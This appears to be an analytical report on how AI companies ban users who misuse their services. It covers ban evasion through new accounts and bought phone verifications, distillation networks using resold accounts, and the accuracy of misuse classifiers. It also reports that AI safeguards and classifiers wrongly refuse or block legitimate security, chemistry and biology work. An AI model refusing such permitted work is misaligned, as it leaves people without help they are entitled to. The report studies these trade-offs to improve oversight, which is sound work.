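| Group | What the user sees after the violation |
|---|---|
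| 1 | The refusal only |
| 2 | The refusal and a message naming the rule |
| 3 | The same message, plus a statement that further violations will lead to a ban |

The difference between groups 1 and 2 would measure the effect of knowing the rule and that the company had noticed. The difference between groups 2 and 3 would measure the effect of the threat. To learn whether severity matters, the company could divide group 3 again, threatening some users with a week's suspension and others with a permanent ban, and then carry out the threat it made to each.

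The main outcome should be how many users try to break the rules again, whether or not the model refuses. Because a warning might teach people to avoid the classifier, reviewers would have to count these attempts in a random sample of later conversations, without knowing which message each user had received. The company would also need to include people who quit the service in the results, and look for signs that they had returned under new accounts. It would also be useful to count how many honest users quit after a mistaken warning.

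If 20 percent of users would reoffend after a refusal alone, such a trial would need about 6,000 accounts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 18 percent. A company that bans millions of accounts a year should have enough cases, although reading the conversations would be expensive.

The trial would still miss people who are deterred before their first violation, because they never trigger the warning that would enter them in the experiment. To study them, a company could announce a new penalty to a random selection of all its users and compare that group's first violations with everyone else's. The announcement would have to stay within the group, but users who talk online might spread it within days.

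## Whether a banned user can come back

Bail and account bans are least alike in how easily people can evade them. A defendant who flees can be arrested on a warrant issued in their name, but a banned AI user may be able to open another account or move to a different company.

### What a ban really costs

A user who risks a ban stands to lose the value of access or the cost of replacing it, whichever is smaller. Someone who values access at $500 and can replace it for $50 stands to lose only $50, because he would pay the $50 rather than go without. In the compliance formula, r would be 50.

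A banned user can also switch to a rival service, but must pay its price, go through the trouble of moving, and accept whatever it does less well. The figures in this table are invented.

| User | Value of access | Cost of a new account | Cost of switching to a rival | Real stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | $20 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| Scammer | $500 | $50 | $120 | $50 |
| Software firm | $50,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

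The occasional user would give up rather than come back, so he loses everything the account was worth to him, while the scammer loses a tenth of what his was worth. If the company made new accounts cost $300, the scammer's loss would rise only to $120, because he would switch to the rival.

The cost of coming back also depends on how long each new account lasts. Suppose a year's access is worth $500 to the scammer, and the company finds and bans each new account after a month. He would need about twelve accounts a year, costing $600 in total, and would do better to switch or stop. A company can therefore make coming back more expensive by recognising returning users faster, even if opening an account stays cheap.

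### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens to a community whose members can shed a bad reputation by changing their names. Players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record of past play under each name. After every round some players leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

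If names are permanent, players can keep order by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who breaks the rules gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a rule-breaker comes back as a newcomer and escapes the punishment.

The community can still protect itself by treating all newcomers badly. Veterans cheat them some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own, which Friedman and Resnick call paying their dues. A veteran who cheats and changes his name has to go through this again. But honest newcomers have to go through it too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

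If a share α of the players leaves each round, the dues reduce the benefit of full cooperation by a fraction α/(2 − α), which is about 5 percent if a tenth leave and 14 percent if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

Charging for each new name avoids the mistreatment but can keep poor players out. In one of their examples, rich players mind a fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds can gain only about 10 in total, so he never joins.

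AI companies could also make newcomers earn trust, for example by giving new accounts lower limits until they have a record of harmless use. Without such limits, a banned user who returns may not have to earn any trust. This is an inference from a model of people who need each other's trust.

### The price of a new account

Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and vendors openly sell these confirmations for fake accounts. Researchers at Cambridge track the prices on more than 500 platforms in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

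| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also differ between platforms, from about $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Some of these purchases fail. The researchers were able to verify fake American Facebook accounts 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. At the average American price, a buyer with the lower success rate and no refunds would still pay only about $1.24 per working account.

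The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell verifications. But according to *What does phone verification look like?*, OpenAI no longer requires a phone number for a new ChatGPT account, only for a customer's first API key. The price of a text-message verification therefore doesn't show the minimum cost of returning to ChatGPT. A banned free user whom OpenAI doesn't recognise may lose only a few minutes and whatever was stored in the old account.

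### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy explained what had happened in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary 2026).

An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. OpenAI staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the attacker's second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

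O’Leary promised several changes:

- OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users and give priority to the most dangerous.
- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violent activity.
- It would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and keep working on its criteria for referrals.
- It would direct users in distress to help in their own area.

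OpenAI had loosened the referral criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

OpenAI has said that the attacker kept talking to ChatGPT on the second account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In April, Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) noted that the public doesn't know what she wrote there or when. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province her chat records, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

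Victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI in California. They allege that its reviewers recommended telling the police and that senior staff overruled them. One family also alleges that the ban only deactivated the account and was easy to get round. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

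The case shows that a ban can fail to keep a dangerous person out, and that the company may not notice. We can't tell from it how often this happens. Journalists looked into this ban because of the attack, and nobody would report on a banned user who gave up and did nothing. We also don't know whether the second account contributed to the attack.

A police referral might have prevented the attack, as the province claims, but that is uncertain too. AP reported that the attacker already had a history of mental health contacts with the police. Officers might have taken a warning more seriously because of that history, or treated it as just another contact.

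The case is also not good evidence on deterrence. Someone prepared to die in an attack has little reason to fear losing a chatbot account, however hard it is to replace. A ban can help against such a person only by withholding the service or prompting someone to intervene.

A banned user can also return because the company restores his account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit over a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's system deactivated his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a reviewer decided the next day that the deactivation was a mistake. A judge has since kept the account blocked. If the allegation is true, a review meant to protect innocent users restored a dangerous user's access.

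### How often banned users return

No platform appears to have published the share of its banned users who come back. The most detailed evidence is from Wikipedia. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied people whom moderators had caught using several accounts. They found 8,551 who had opened a new account after a ban and then lost that one too, and compared each person's first banned account with its replacement.

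| Median | First account | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Time active | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Number of edits | 15 | 6 |

Half of the replacements appeared within about 4 days and 20 hours of the ban. Most lasted less time than the original, but 31.8 percent lasted longer. Many people also returned repeatedly. Before the researchers limited the data to one return per person, it included 32,661 returns, nearly four per person.

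The data include only returning users whom Wikipedia caught and banned again. Anyone who came back unnoticed is missing, so the typical replacement account may last longer than 3.5 days. People who returned and behaved well are missing too. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from Reddit suggesting that its moderators identify only about 10 percent of the people who evade bans.

People who returned had also been active for longer and made more edits on their first accounts. Malicious users with no known replacement account had typically been active for only 4 hours and made 3 edits. This fits the idea that people replace access they value highly, although some of these users may have returned unnoticed.

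A new username doesn't always belong to a returning member. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examines an extremist forum that lost about 30 percent of its users after other companies disrupted its service. The researchers judged that only about 5 percent of the 1,571 usernames that appeared afterwards belonged to returning members. But the forum hadn't banned its members, and most could recover their old accounts by resetting their passwords. They had little need for new names, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people return after a ban.

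### Organised networks

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that scam networks very often try to start again after OpenAI bans them, changing some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection. The networks it covers probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT mainly to translate and write messages. The report gives no count of the networks that tried to return or succeeded, and OpenAI can describe only the attempts it noticed.

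Some groups treat bans as routine and plan for them. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a covert influence operation, probably from China, whose planning documents covered how to keep its social media accounts going despite enforcement.

Anthropic has reported much larger networks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 each.

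The companies gained access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. Banning one account would have cut that network's capacity by less than 0.01 percent, so even if replacing it were expensive, the ban would have had little effect unless Anthropic found many accounts together.

These were well-funded companies seeking something they could not legally buy, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. An individual who wants help with a phishing email has far less money and may not know how to return after a ban. The figures show what a determined organisation can do, but we can't infer from them how an ordinary banned user behaves.

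### Rival services and models without accounts

Research on social platforms shows that people differ greatly in how readily they leave. Reddit banned two communities, FatPeopleHate and GreatAwakening, which was devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) estimates that 20 percent of FatPeopleHate's users left Reddit afterwards, compared with more than 40 percent of GreatAwakening's. Some members of both moved to Voat, a similar site. Reddit had closed the communities without banning each member, so most of those who left could have stayed.

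*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studies users of Gettr, a smaller rival to Twitter. It compares those whom Twitter had suspended with similar users who could still use Twitter. The suspended users stayed active on Gettr for longer, while the others tended to go back to Twitter. A new Twitter account was apparently a poor substitute for the old one, perhaps because people with a following could not take it with them.

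Niverthi and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of people who moved to Gab, another small network, after Twitter suspended them. They became more active there but had a smaller audience. A chatbot user who moves to another service has no audience to lose, but may get worse answers there and lose any work stored in the old account.

A ban restricts a user even less if they can turn to open-weight models. Anyone with suitable equipment can download and run one without an account that a company could close. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that their abilities could spread beyond any government's control if their makers released them openly.

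Someone who can run an open-weight model can't have much more at stake in a ban than the banned service's advantage over that model. If both can write a convincing phishing email, a ban barely hinders a phisher, even if the company checks every user's passport. A ban matters more when the user needs something only the best commercial models can do. The stake will therefore shrink or grow with the gap between commercial and open-weight models.

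### What a ban still achieves

A banned user who returns may still lose time. If every gap between accounts and every replacement account on Wikipedia lasted the median time, a returning vandal would have a working account only about 42 percent of the time. This partial incapacitation could seriously hinder someone with a deadline but hardly affect a network with thousands of spare accounts.

A user also loses the old account's history, which may have earned some trust. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (2022) found that among accounts Twitter suspended during two major geopolitical events, new ones didn't last as long as equally active old ones. Twitter may have been more suspicious of new accounts, or more of them may have been obvious spam. Either way, someone who returned with a new account could expect to lose it sooner.

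A ban also leaves the company with a record of what the user did, which it can use to recognise the same person or warn others. OpenAI and Meta each shared information about scammers that helped with further investigations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could give the police information about both accounts, though only after the attack.

Sometimes a company can learn more by waiting to ban an account. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the operators redirect nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If Anthropic had banned every account at the first sign of misuse, it might have missed this. But waiting also lets the misuse continue, which would be hard to justify if the user were planning an attack.

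### Making it harder to return

Measures that make it harder for banned users to return also make mistaken bans more harmful. At present, an innocent user who loses an appeal may be able to open another account. If identity checks made this impossible, the mistaken ban would be permanent. In the earlier example of a service that acts after three flags, 198 of the 288 penalised users were innocent, so making it equally hard for everyone to return would mostly burden people who had done nothing wrong.

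The table compares the main measures. Most of its entries are inferences, because no AI company has published a test of how the measures affect returning users.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Opening another account in the same name | Accounts in someone else's name, rival services | Less privacy, exclusion of people without documents |
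| One pseudonym per person | Returning under a new pseudonym | Accounts through someone else, rival services | Dependence on whoever issues the pseudonyms |
| Trusted-access programme | Regaining the riskiest capabilities | Misuse of the ordinary service | Exclusion of legitimate users who lack credentials |
| Sharing information between companies | Switching to another provider | Open-weight models | One company's mistake can spread to others |
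| Police referral | Continuing a violent plan under any account | Plans that reviewers fail to recognise | Police attention for harmless people |

Phone verification prices give some idea of what identity checks can do. The average verification costs $5 in Japan, about nineteen times as much as in the United States, partly because Japan's rules are stricter. That could deter someone who needs thousands of accounts, but it is very little for a scammer who needs one. National rules also have limited reach. By September 2025, after Russia banned third-party registrations, vendors had stopped selling verifications registered there but still sold those from other countries.

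A company could demand a passport instead, which would be harder to replace than a phone number. But many people have good reasons not to give their names. Wikipedia doesn't require personal details, partly because exposure could threaten some contributors' careers or safety. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner may have the same concern, and a leak of a database linking such conversations to passports would put users at serious risk.

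Ford and Strauss argue that people escape accountability online because they can discard their identities, and that anonymity itself is usually not to blame. They propose giving each person one lasting pseudonym, obtained by attending a gathering in person. Friedman and Resnick suggest that a trusted intermediary could issue the pseudonyms instead. It would check who each person was and sign only one certificate for them, without seeing the pseudonym on it, much as someone can sign a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The company could then ban the pseudonym without learning the user's name.

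A ban is harder to escape when more services accept the same pseudonym. If all the main AI companies used one system, a banned user could no longer get around a ban by switching between them. But a mistaken ban could shut an innocent person out of all of them, and the companies could combine records of what the same pseudonym did on each service. A banned user could still borrow another person's certificate.

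**Trusted-access programmes** subject fewer people to checks, because a company can leave its ordinary service open to everyone and require checks only for the riskiest uses, as OpenAI does for some work in the life sciences. A banned user who opens a new account then regains the ordinary service but not the restricted capabilities. But independent researchers and students may find it hard to qualify, and such programmes attract impostors. Anthropic has tightened verification for security research programmes and other kinds of account because networks were exploiting them.

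**Police referral** is closest to a court's warrant, because it applies to the person, whichever account or company they use next. It is also the most intrusive measure. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged conversations about violence, and 10 of the users are planning an attack. If the reviewers refer 9 of those 10 and just 1 percent of the others, they refer 109 people, of whom 100 are harmless. Armed officers might visit some of those 100 over a short story or an angry remark.

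OpenAI hasn't said how many more users it expects to refer to the police under its looser criteria, although O'Leary promised to work with Canada on transparency about referrals. Referrals also conflict with the most private way to keep banned users out, which is to know users only by certified pseudonyms. A company that did this could stop a dangerous person from returning, but it might have no name to give the police.

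## Where to set the threshold for a ban

The harder a ban is to escape, the more a mistaken one harms an innocent user. A company that strengthens its bans therefore has to decide how many wrongful ones it will accept. It has to consider the severity of the penalty along with the threshold, because a threshold that is reasonable for a ten-second delay may be far too low for the loss of an account.

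### One classifier, four rules

In an invented example, a service has a million accounts, and 1 in 1,000 misuses it. A classifier scores every message. Scores average 0 for innocent messages and 2 for misuse, and both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For now, the example assumes that misusers send only prohibited requests. The company can judge each account on a single message or add up the scores of ten.

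| Rule for a ban | Misusers banned, of 1,000 | Innocent users banned, of 999,000 | Detection gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message above 1 | 841 | 158,500 | 0.68 | 0.5% |
| One message above 4 | 23 | 32 | 0.02 | 42% |
| Ten messages totalling more than 10 | 999 | 782 | nearly 1 | 56% |
| Ten messages totalling more than 14 | 971 | 5 | 0.97 | 99.5% |

With a threshold of 1, the company bans 84 percent of misusers and 16 percent of innocent users, which means it bans 188 innocent users for every misuser. Raising the threshold to 4 spares nearly all innocent users but bans only 2 percent of misusers.

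The detection gap is a misuser's chance of a ban minus an innocent user's, whereas precision, the share of bans that are correct, depends on the ratio of those chances. That ratio is about 5 at a threshold of 1 and about 700 at a threshold of 4. Because innocent users outnumber misusers by 999 to 1, the ratio has to reach 999 before half of the bans are correct.

The compliance formula multiplies the gap by the stakes, so a ban at a threshold of 4 would have to take away 30 times as much as a ban at a threshold of 1 to give people the same reason to obey. Innocent users as a group would then lose far less, because 32 people losing 30 units each lose 960 units, while 158,500 people losing 1 unit each lose 158,500. But a ban can't take away more than the account is worth. Many people would also think it unfair to impose such a heavy loss on 32 innocent users to catch 23 misusers.

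Real classifiers also have low precision when misuse is rare. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an AI model's internal activity. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages when the researchers set it to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions. If a company banned accounts at those rates, and 1 in 1,000 accounts belonged to a misuser, fewer than 2 percent of its bans would be correct. The harmless sessions were deliberately difficult to classify, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

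*HALLMARK* (2026) found the same problem in AI tools that check papers for invented citations. If 2 percent of citations were invented, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more of the invented ones, but its flags were right more than twice as often because it raised far fewer false alarms.

### Adding up messages by account

Adding up the scores of ten messages works so well because the gap between the two groups' averages grows faster than the spread within each group. The totals average 0 for innocent users and 20 for misusers, while the standard deviation grows only from 1 to about 3.2. A total of 10 is therefore more than three standard deviations from either average.

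The drawback is that a misuser makes ten attempts before the company acts. Ten spam messages do limited damage, but ten requests about a pathogen might do a lot. Misusers can also mix in harmless messages. Someone who sends five prohibited requests and five innocent ones has an average total of 10, so he escapes the third rule half the time and the fourth nine times in ten.

If a company instead banned anyone with a single high-scoring message, however many harmless ones surrounded it, heavy users like the earlier one with a thousand innocent prompts would lose their accounts by mistake more often. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes the same bias against long conversations.

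The example also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. But a classifier that misclassifies a security tester's first message will probably misclassify the next one about the same job. If the correlation between the scores of any two messages from the same user is ρ, the variance of a ten-message total is 10 + 90ρ. A modest correlation of 0.2 raises it from 10 to 28. With a ban threshold of 10, the company would then ban about 29,000 innocent users instead of 782, and precision would fall from 56 to 3 percent.

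Reading more messages would help only a little. Even if the company averaged the scores of an unlimited number of messages from each user and banned everyone with an average above 1, it would still ban about 12,700 innocent people whose ordinary work this classifier always scores as suspicious.

There is good evidence that classifiers' mistakes cluster on harmless requests about sensitive or specialist subjects. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, flagged 0.7 percent of short, ordinary coding prompts, 6.7 percent of short, harmless questions about security, and 11.5 percent of longer harmless conversations about security. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an older Anthropic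 system that guards against weapons-related requests raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of easier chemistry questions and 26 percent of expert ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted more mistakes on security questions. When they chose a threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. This protects the great majority of users, but people who work in security bear more of the mistakes.

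According to its help pages, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account, including unrelated ones, if many of the account's recent requests look risky for cybersecurity or biology. The checks are temporary, and OpenAI tells users that seeing a notice does not mean it has found a violation. A biologist may wait longer for help with something unrelated, such as a holiday itinerary, but this is a small loss compared with a ban.

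Account-level measures can harm specialists even when they stop short of a ban. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it sent high-risk traffic to an older model that was less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that this could affect legitimate security work, and said OpenAI planned to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases. Checking individual requests would limit the harm from a false alarm but lose some of the accuracy that comes from looking at many messages. The later help pages, which cover GPT-5.6, still describe some account-level checks.

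### Why wrongful bans weaken deterrence

A wrongful ban harms an innocent person and weakens the incentive to obey the rules. In the first row of the table, a misuser has an 84 percent chance of a ban, but a user who obeys the rules still has a 16 percent chance. Obeying therefore improves a user's chance of keeping the account by only 68 percentage points.

With the compliance costs from Penn and Patty's numerical example and stakes of 1, a gap of 0.68 leads 64 percent of people to comply. If the company could catch the same share of misusers without banning anyone by mistake, 75 percent would comply. Few people on a real AI service need the threat of a penalty to comply, so the effect on total misuse would be smaller but in the same direction.

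Wrongful bans weaken the incentive to obey the rules most for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If a security tester's innocent messages have an average score of 1 rather than 0, half of them score above a threshold of 1, and the gap between the tester's chances of a ban with and without misuse is only 0.34. The same ban then gives the tester half as much reason to obey as it gives an ordinary user.

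A classifier that catches slightly fewer misusers can therefore deter more of them. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of toxin sequences and 38 percent of harmless biological sequences, a gap of 45 points. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 76 percent of toxin sequences, but it also refused just 7 percent of harmless ones, a gap of about 70 points. These were refusals rather than bans, but if a company counted each refusal towards a ban, users would have a stronger reason to avoid toxins with Opus.

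### When one success could be catastrophic

How sure a company should be before it bans someone depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wheeler makes this comparison for jail. If a crime costs society $10,000 and a defendant has a 30 percent chance of committing one, releasing him has an expected cost of $3,000. Holding him for 90 days costs $4,700, so the court should release him. With these figures, jail is worthwhile only if the risk is above 47 percent.

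Suppose a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $200. If banning a spammer prevents $50 of harm, the company should ban an account only if it is at least 80 percent sure the user is a spammer. If banning a misuser prevents $1 million of harm on average, a 0.02 percent chance that the user is a misuser is enough.

This is the main argument for severe bans at low thresholds, but the last figure would also justify banning every account before reading any messages, because 0.1 percent of accounts in the example belong to misusers. If one successful misuse could be that harmful, the company should remove the dangerous capability from the ordinary service and offer it only to people it has checked.

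A better argument for early bans is that misusers can keep trying. Suppose the company refuses every message above 1 but bans no one. A misuser who sends ten prohibited requests has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter. If the company bans him at the first flag, his chance falls to 16 percent, because his first request has to get through. But if he can open ten accounts and try once on each, his chance is 82 percent again. A ban at the first flag is therefore much more useful when banned users can't easily open new accounts.

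With this classifier, such a rule would also ban 82 percent of innocent users by their tenth message. The rule makes sense only with a far more accurate classifier, or on topics that few innocent people ask about.

A company can also act early if it has a second kind of evidence. Suppose half of misusers hide their location, compared with 1 in 100 innocent users, and that hiding it is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Banning only people who both hide their location and score above 1 would raise precision from 0.5 percent to 21 percent, but it would miss the misusers who don't hide their location.

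Anthropic seems to have relied on several signs when it cut off researchers it suspected of possible bioweapon work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and took steps to obscure the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen. The concealment is a reason for suspicion, but a scientist in an unsupported country might hide his location just to use Claude.

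### Starting with milder steps

Most of the harm that a low threshold prevents can be prevented without a ban. Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of attacks on the AI model Beam and counted an attack as blocked if their monitor flagged it by the end of the response. The attacks' estimated success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. Attackers who knew about the monitor might have done better, but the result suggests that stopping individual answers can prevent a lot of misuse while the company gathers evidence.

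The threshold can be lower when the consequence is lighter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that its first classifier can raise more false alarms because it only passes a suspicious exchange to a better classifier. In one version of the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first stage sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second. The final version refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, compared with 0.38 percent for the previous generation. Refusing everything the first stage flagged would have made the service unusable for many people.

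A company can apply the same idea to whole accounts. In the invented example, it could run an extra check on any message scoring above 1, move accounts with a total above 10 to a weaker model, and ban only those with a total above 14. Suppose an innocent user loses 1 cent from each check, $5 from the weaker model and $200 from a ban. If everyone sent ten messages, innocent users would lose about $21,000 in total, mostly from the extra checks. If the company instead banned everyone who sent a message scoring above 1, they would lose about $164 million. Correlated mistakes would make the weaker model and the ban more costly.

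Courts also have a range of measures between release and jail. The table matches them with steps an AI company can take. These comparisons are inferences.

| AI service | Closest pretrial condition | What an innocent person loses | What a rule-breaker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Order to stay away from one person or place | One answer | Try again immediately |
| Warning | Release on recognizance, with a reminder of the penalty | Very little | Carry on, at greater risk |
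| Restricted model | Supervised release | The best model's help | Anything the weaker model can assist with |
| Ban | Jail | The account | Return under another name |

A judge chooses a condition at the start, based partly on a forecast, so a defendant can be jailed without having broken any condition of release. An AI company can usually escalate in steps, see how the user responds to each one, and save bans for people who carry on after a warning. This helps most if many people stop after one violation, as the evidence from social platforms suggests.

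The argument against graduated penalties is that a determined misuser gets another chance after each one and learns from it that the company has noticed him. The lighter penalties also won't deter him if they barely inconvenience him. A company could reasonably start with a warning for spam and ban immediately for a clear attempt to build a weapon. It has less reason to ban immediately over a single ambiguous message, because it can refuse that message and look more closely at the account.

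### Users who lose access by mistake

A mistaken ban on an organisation can cut off dozens of people at once, which is a good reason to require more evidence than for a ban on a single user. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Employees lost access to data and to tools they used every day. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic restored access after 15 hours and called the suspension a false positive. Belo's technology chief had complained publicly, and firms without that publicity may have waited longer.

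Software faults can have a similar effect. Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that the bug may have led to about 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform. A company that estimated its error rate before such a bug appeared would be far too confident in its bans.

Several people who work in or around security say that AI companies have banned them by mistake. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is by a man who says he recruits security staff and had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT. OpenAI closed his account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected his appeal. Résumés for such jobs are full of words about hacking, so they could plausibly have triggered a false positive, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they did.

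In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security worker who blogs as chasepd describes losing access to every Anthropic service after ordinary security work. Chasepd says Anthropic also blocked their phone number, so they couldn't return under a new account. They switched to other companies' models and found them better and cheaper. The ban kept chasepd out as intended, but if it was a mistake, it only lost Anthropic a customer.

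Less severe measures can also interrupt legitimate work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that after Claude's safeguards flagged something in a conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again. SC Media counted more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, flagging apparently harmless work. These complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, because most people never file one and some of the complaints may be wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

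An appeal corrects a mistaken ban only if the reviewer notices what the classifier missed. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who lost Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake often had to appeal to another AI system. If the second system learned from similar data, it may repeat the first one's mistakes, so its agreement adds little evidence that the ban was correct.

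### Users who stop asking

Some legitimate users avoid wrongful bans by staying away from topics that might trigger one. Suppose a security engineer values an answer at $2 and her account at $500. If asking carries a 1 percent chance of a wrongful ban, its expected cost is $5, so she doesn't ask. If a false alarm only caused a delay that she would pay $1 to avoid, the expected cost would be 1 cent, and she would ask. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the severity of the penalty is what deters her.

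*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a similar decision by job applicants. A firm screens applicants with a classifier, and those who pass take a costly test, such as a trial period. People don't know whether they will pass the test, but the firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group, which is the share of those passing the screening who proved to be qualified. People apply only if their group's precision is at least the cost of the test divided by the value of the job. If the test costs 40 percent of what the job is worth, people in a group with a precision of 35 percent don't apply.

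Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a firm can decide which groups apply by adjusting its classifier. Groups with few qualified members are the easiest to discourage, and their qualified members stay away too. The applicants in the paper's experiments are simulated, so it doesn't show how real people behave. The paper also doesn't study bans, but AI users who know that a topic often leads to false alarms face a comparable choice about whether to raise it.

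When honest users leave, a classifier can look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI service about software exploits, 10 of them for criminal purposes, and the company bans 90 percent of the criminals and 10 percent of the others. It bans 9 criminals and 99 innocent people, so its precision is 8 percent. If half of the innocent users stop asking about exploits, it bans 9 criminals and about 50 innocent people, and precision rises to 15 percent even though the classifier has not improved. Meanwhile, 495 people have lost a service they were entitled to use. To detect this, a company would have to track how many people in fields such as security and biology stop using its service.

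No AI company appears to have published such figures. The clearest sign that people think this way is the reaction to a ban by Google, where an account can also hold someone's email and photos. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer lost his account while trying to use one of Google's AI coding tools. In November 2026, several well-known developers responded by saying they would avoid Google's models or keep them away from their main accounts. Google restored the account within a day and said its protection against hijacking had made a mistake unrelated to AI use. It added that misuse of its Gemini AI service normally leads to a warning and then to the loss of that service alone.

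The developers were therefore reacting to a penalty that Google says it doesn't normally impose for AI misuse. People may not do what they say they will in a heated online discussion, but their fear makes sense if they believe one false alarm could lock them out of their email. Some suggested opening a spare Google account to try Gemini. An honest user who does this would lose less from a mistaken ban, but the threat of a ban would also do less to deter them from breaking the rules. If many people did this, Google would also find it harder to tell them from banned users who had come back.

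Companies can reduce these harms by checking who people are before judging what they ask. If very few verified security workers are criminals, the company can require much stronger evidence before it bans one of them. OpenAI lets people verify their identity for potentially high-risk cybersecurity work. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares such programmes to banks' identity checks and argues that offensive security research should not come from anonymous accounts.

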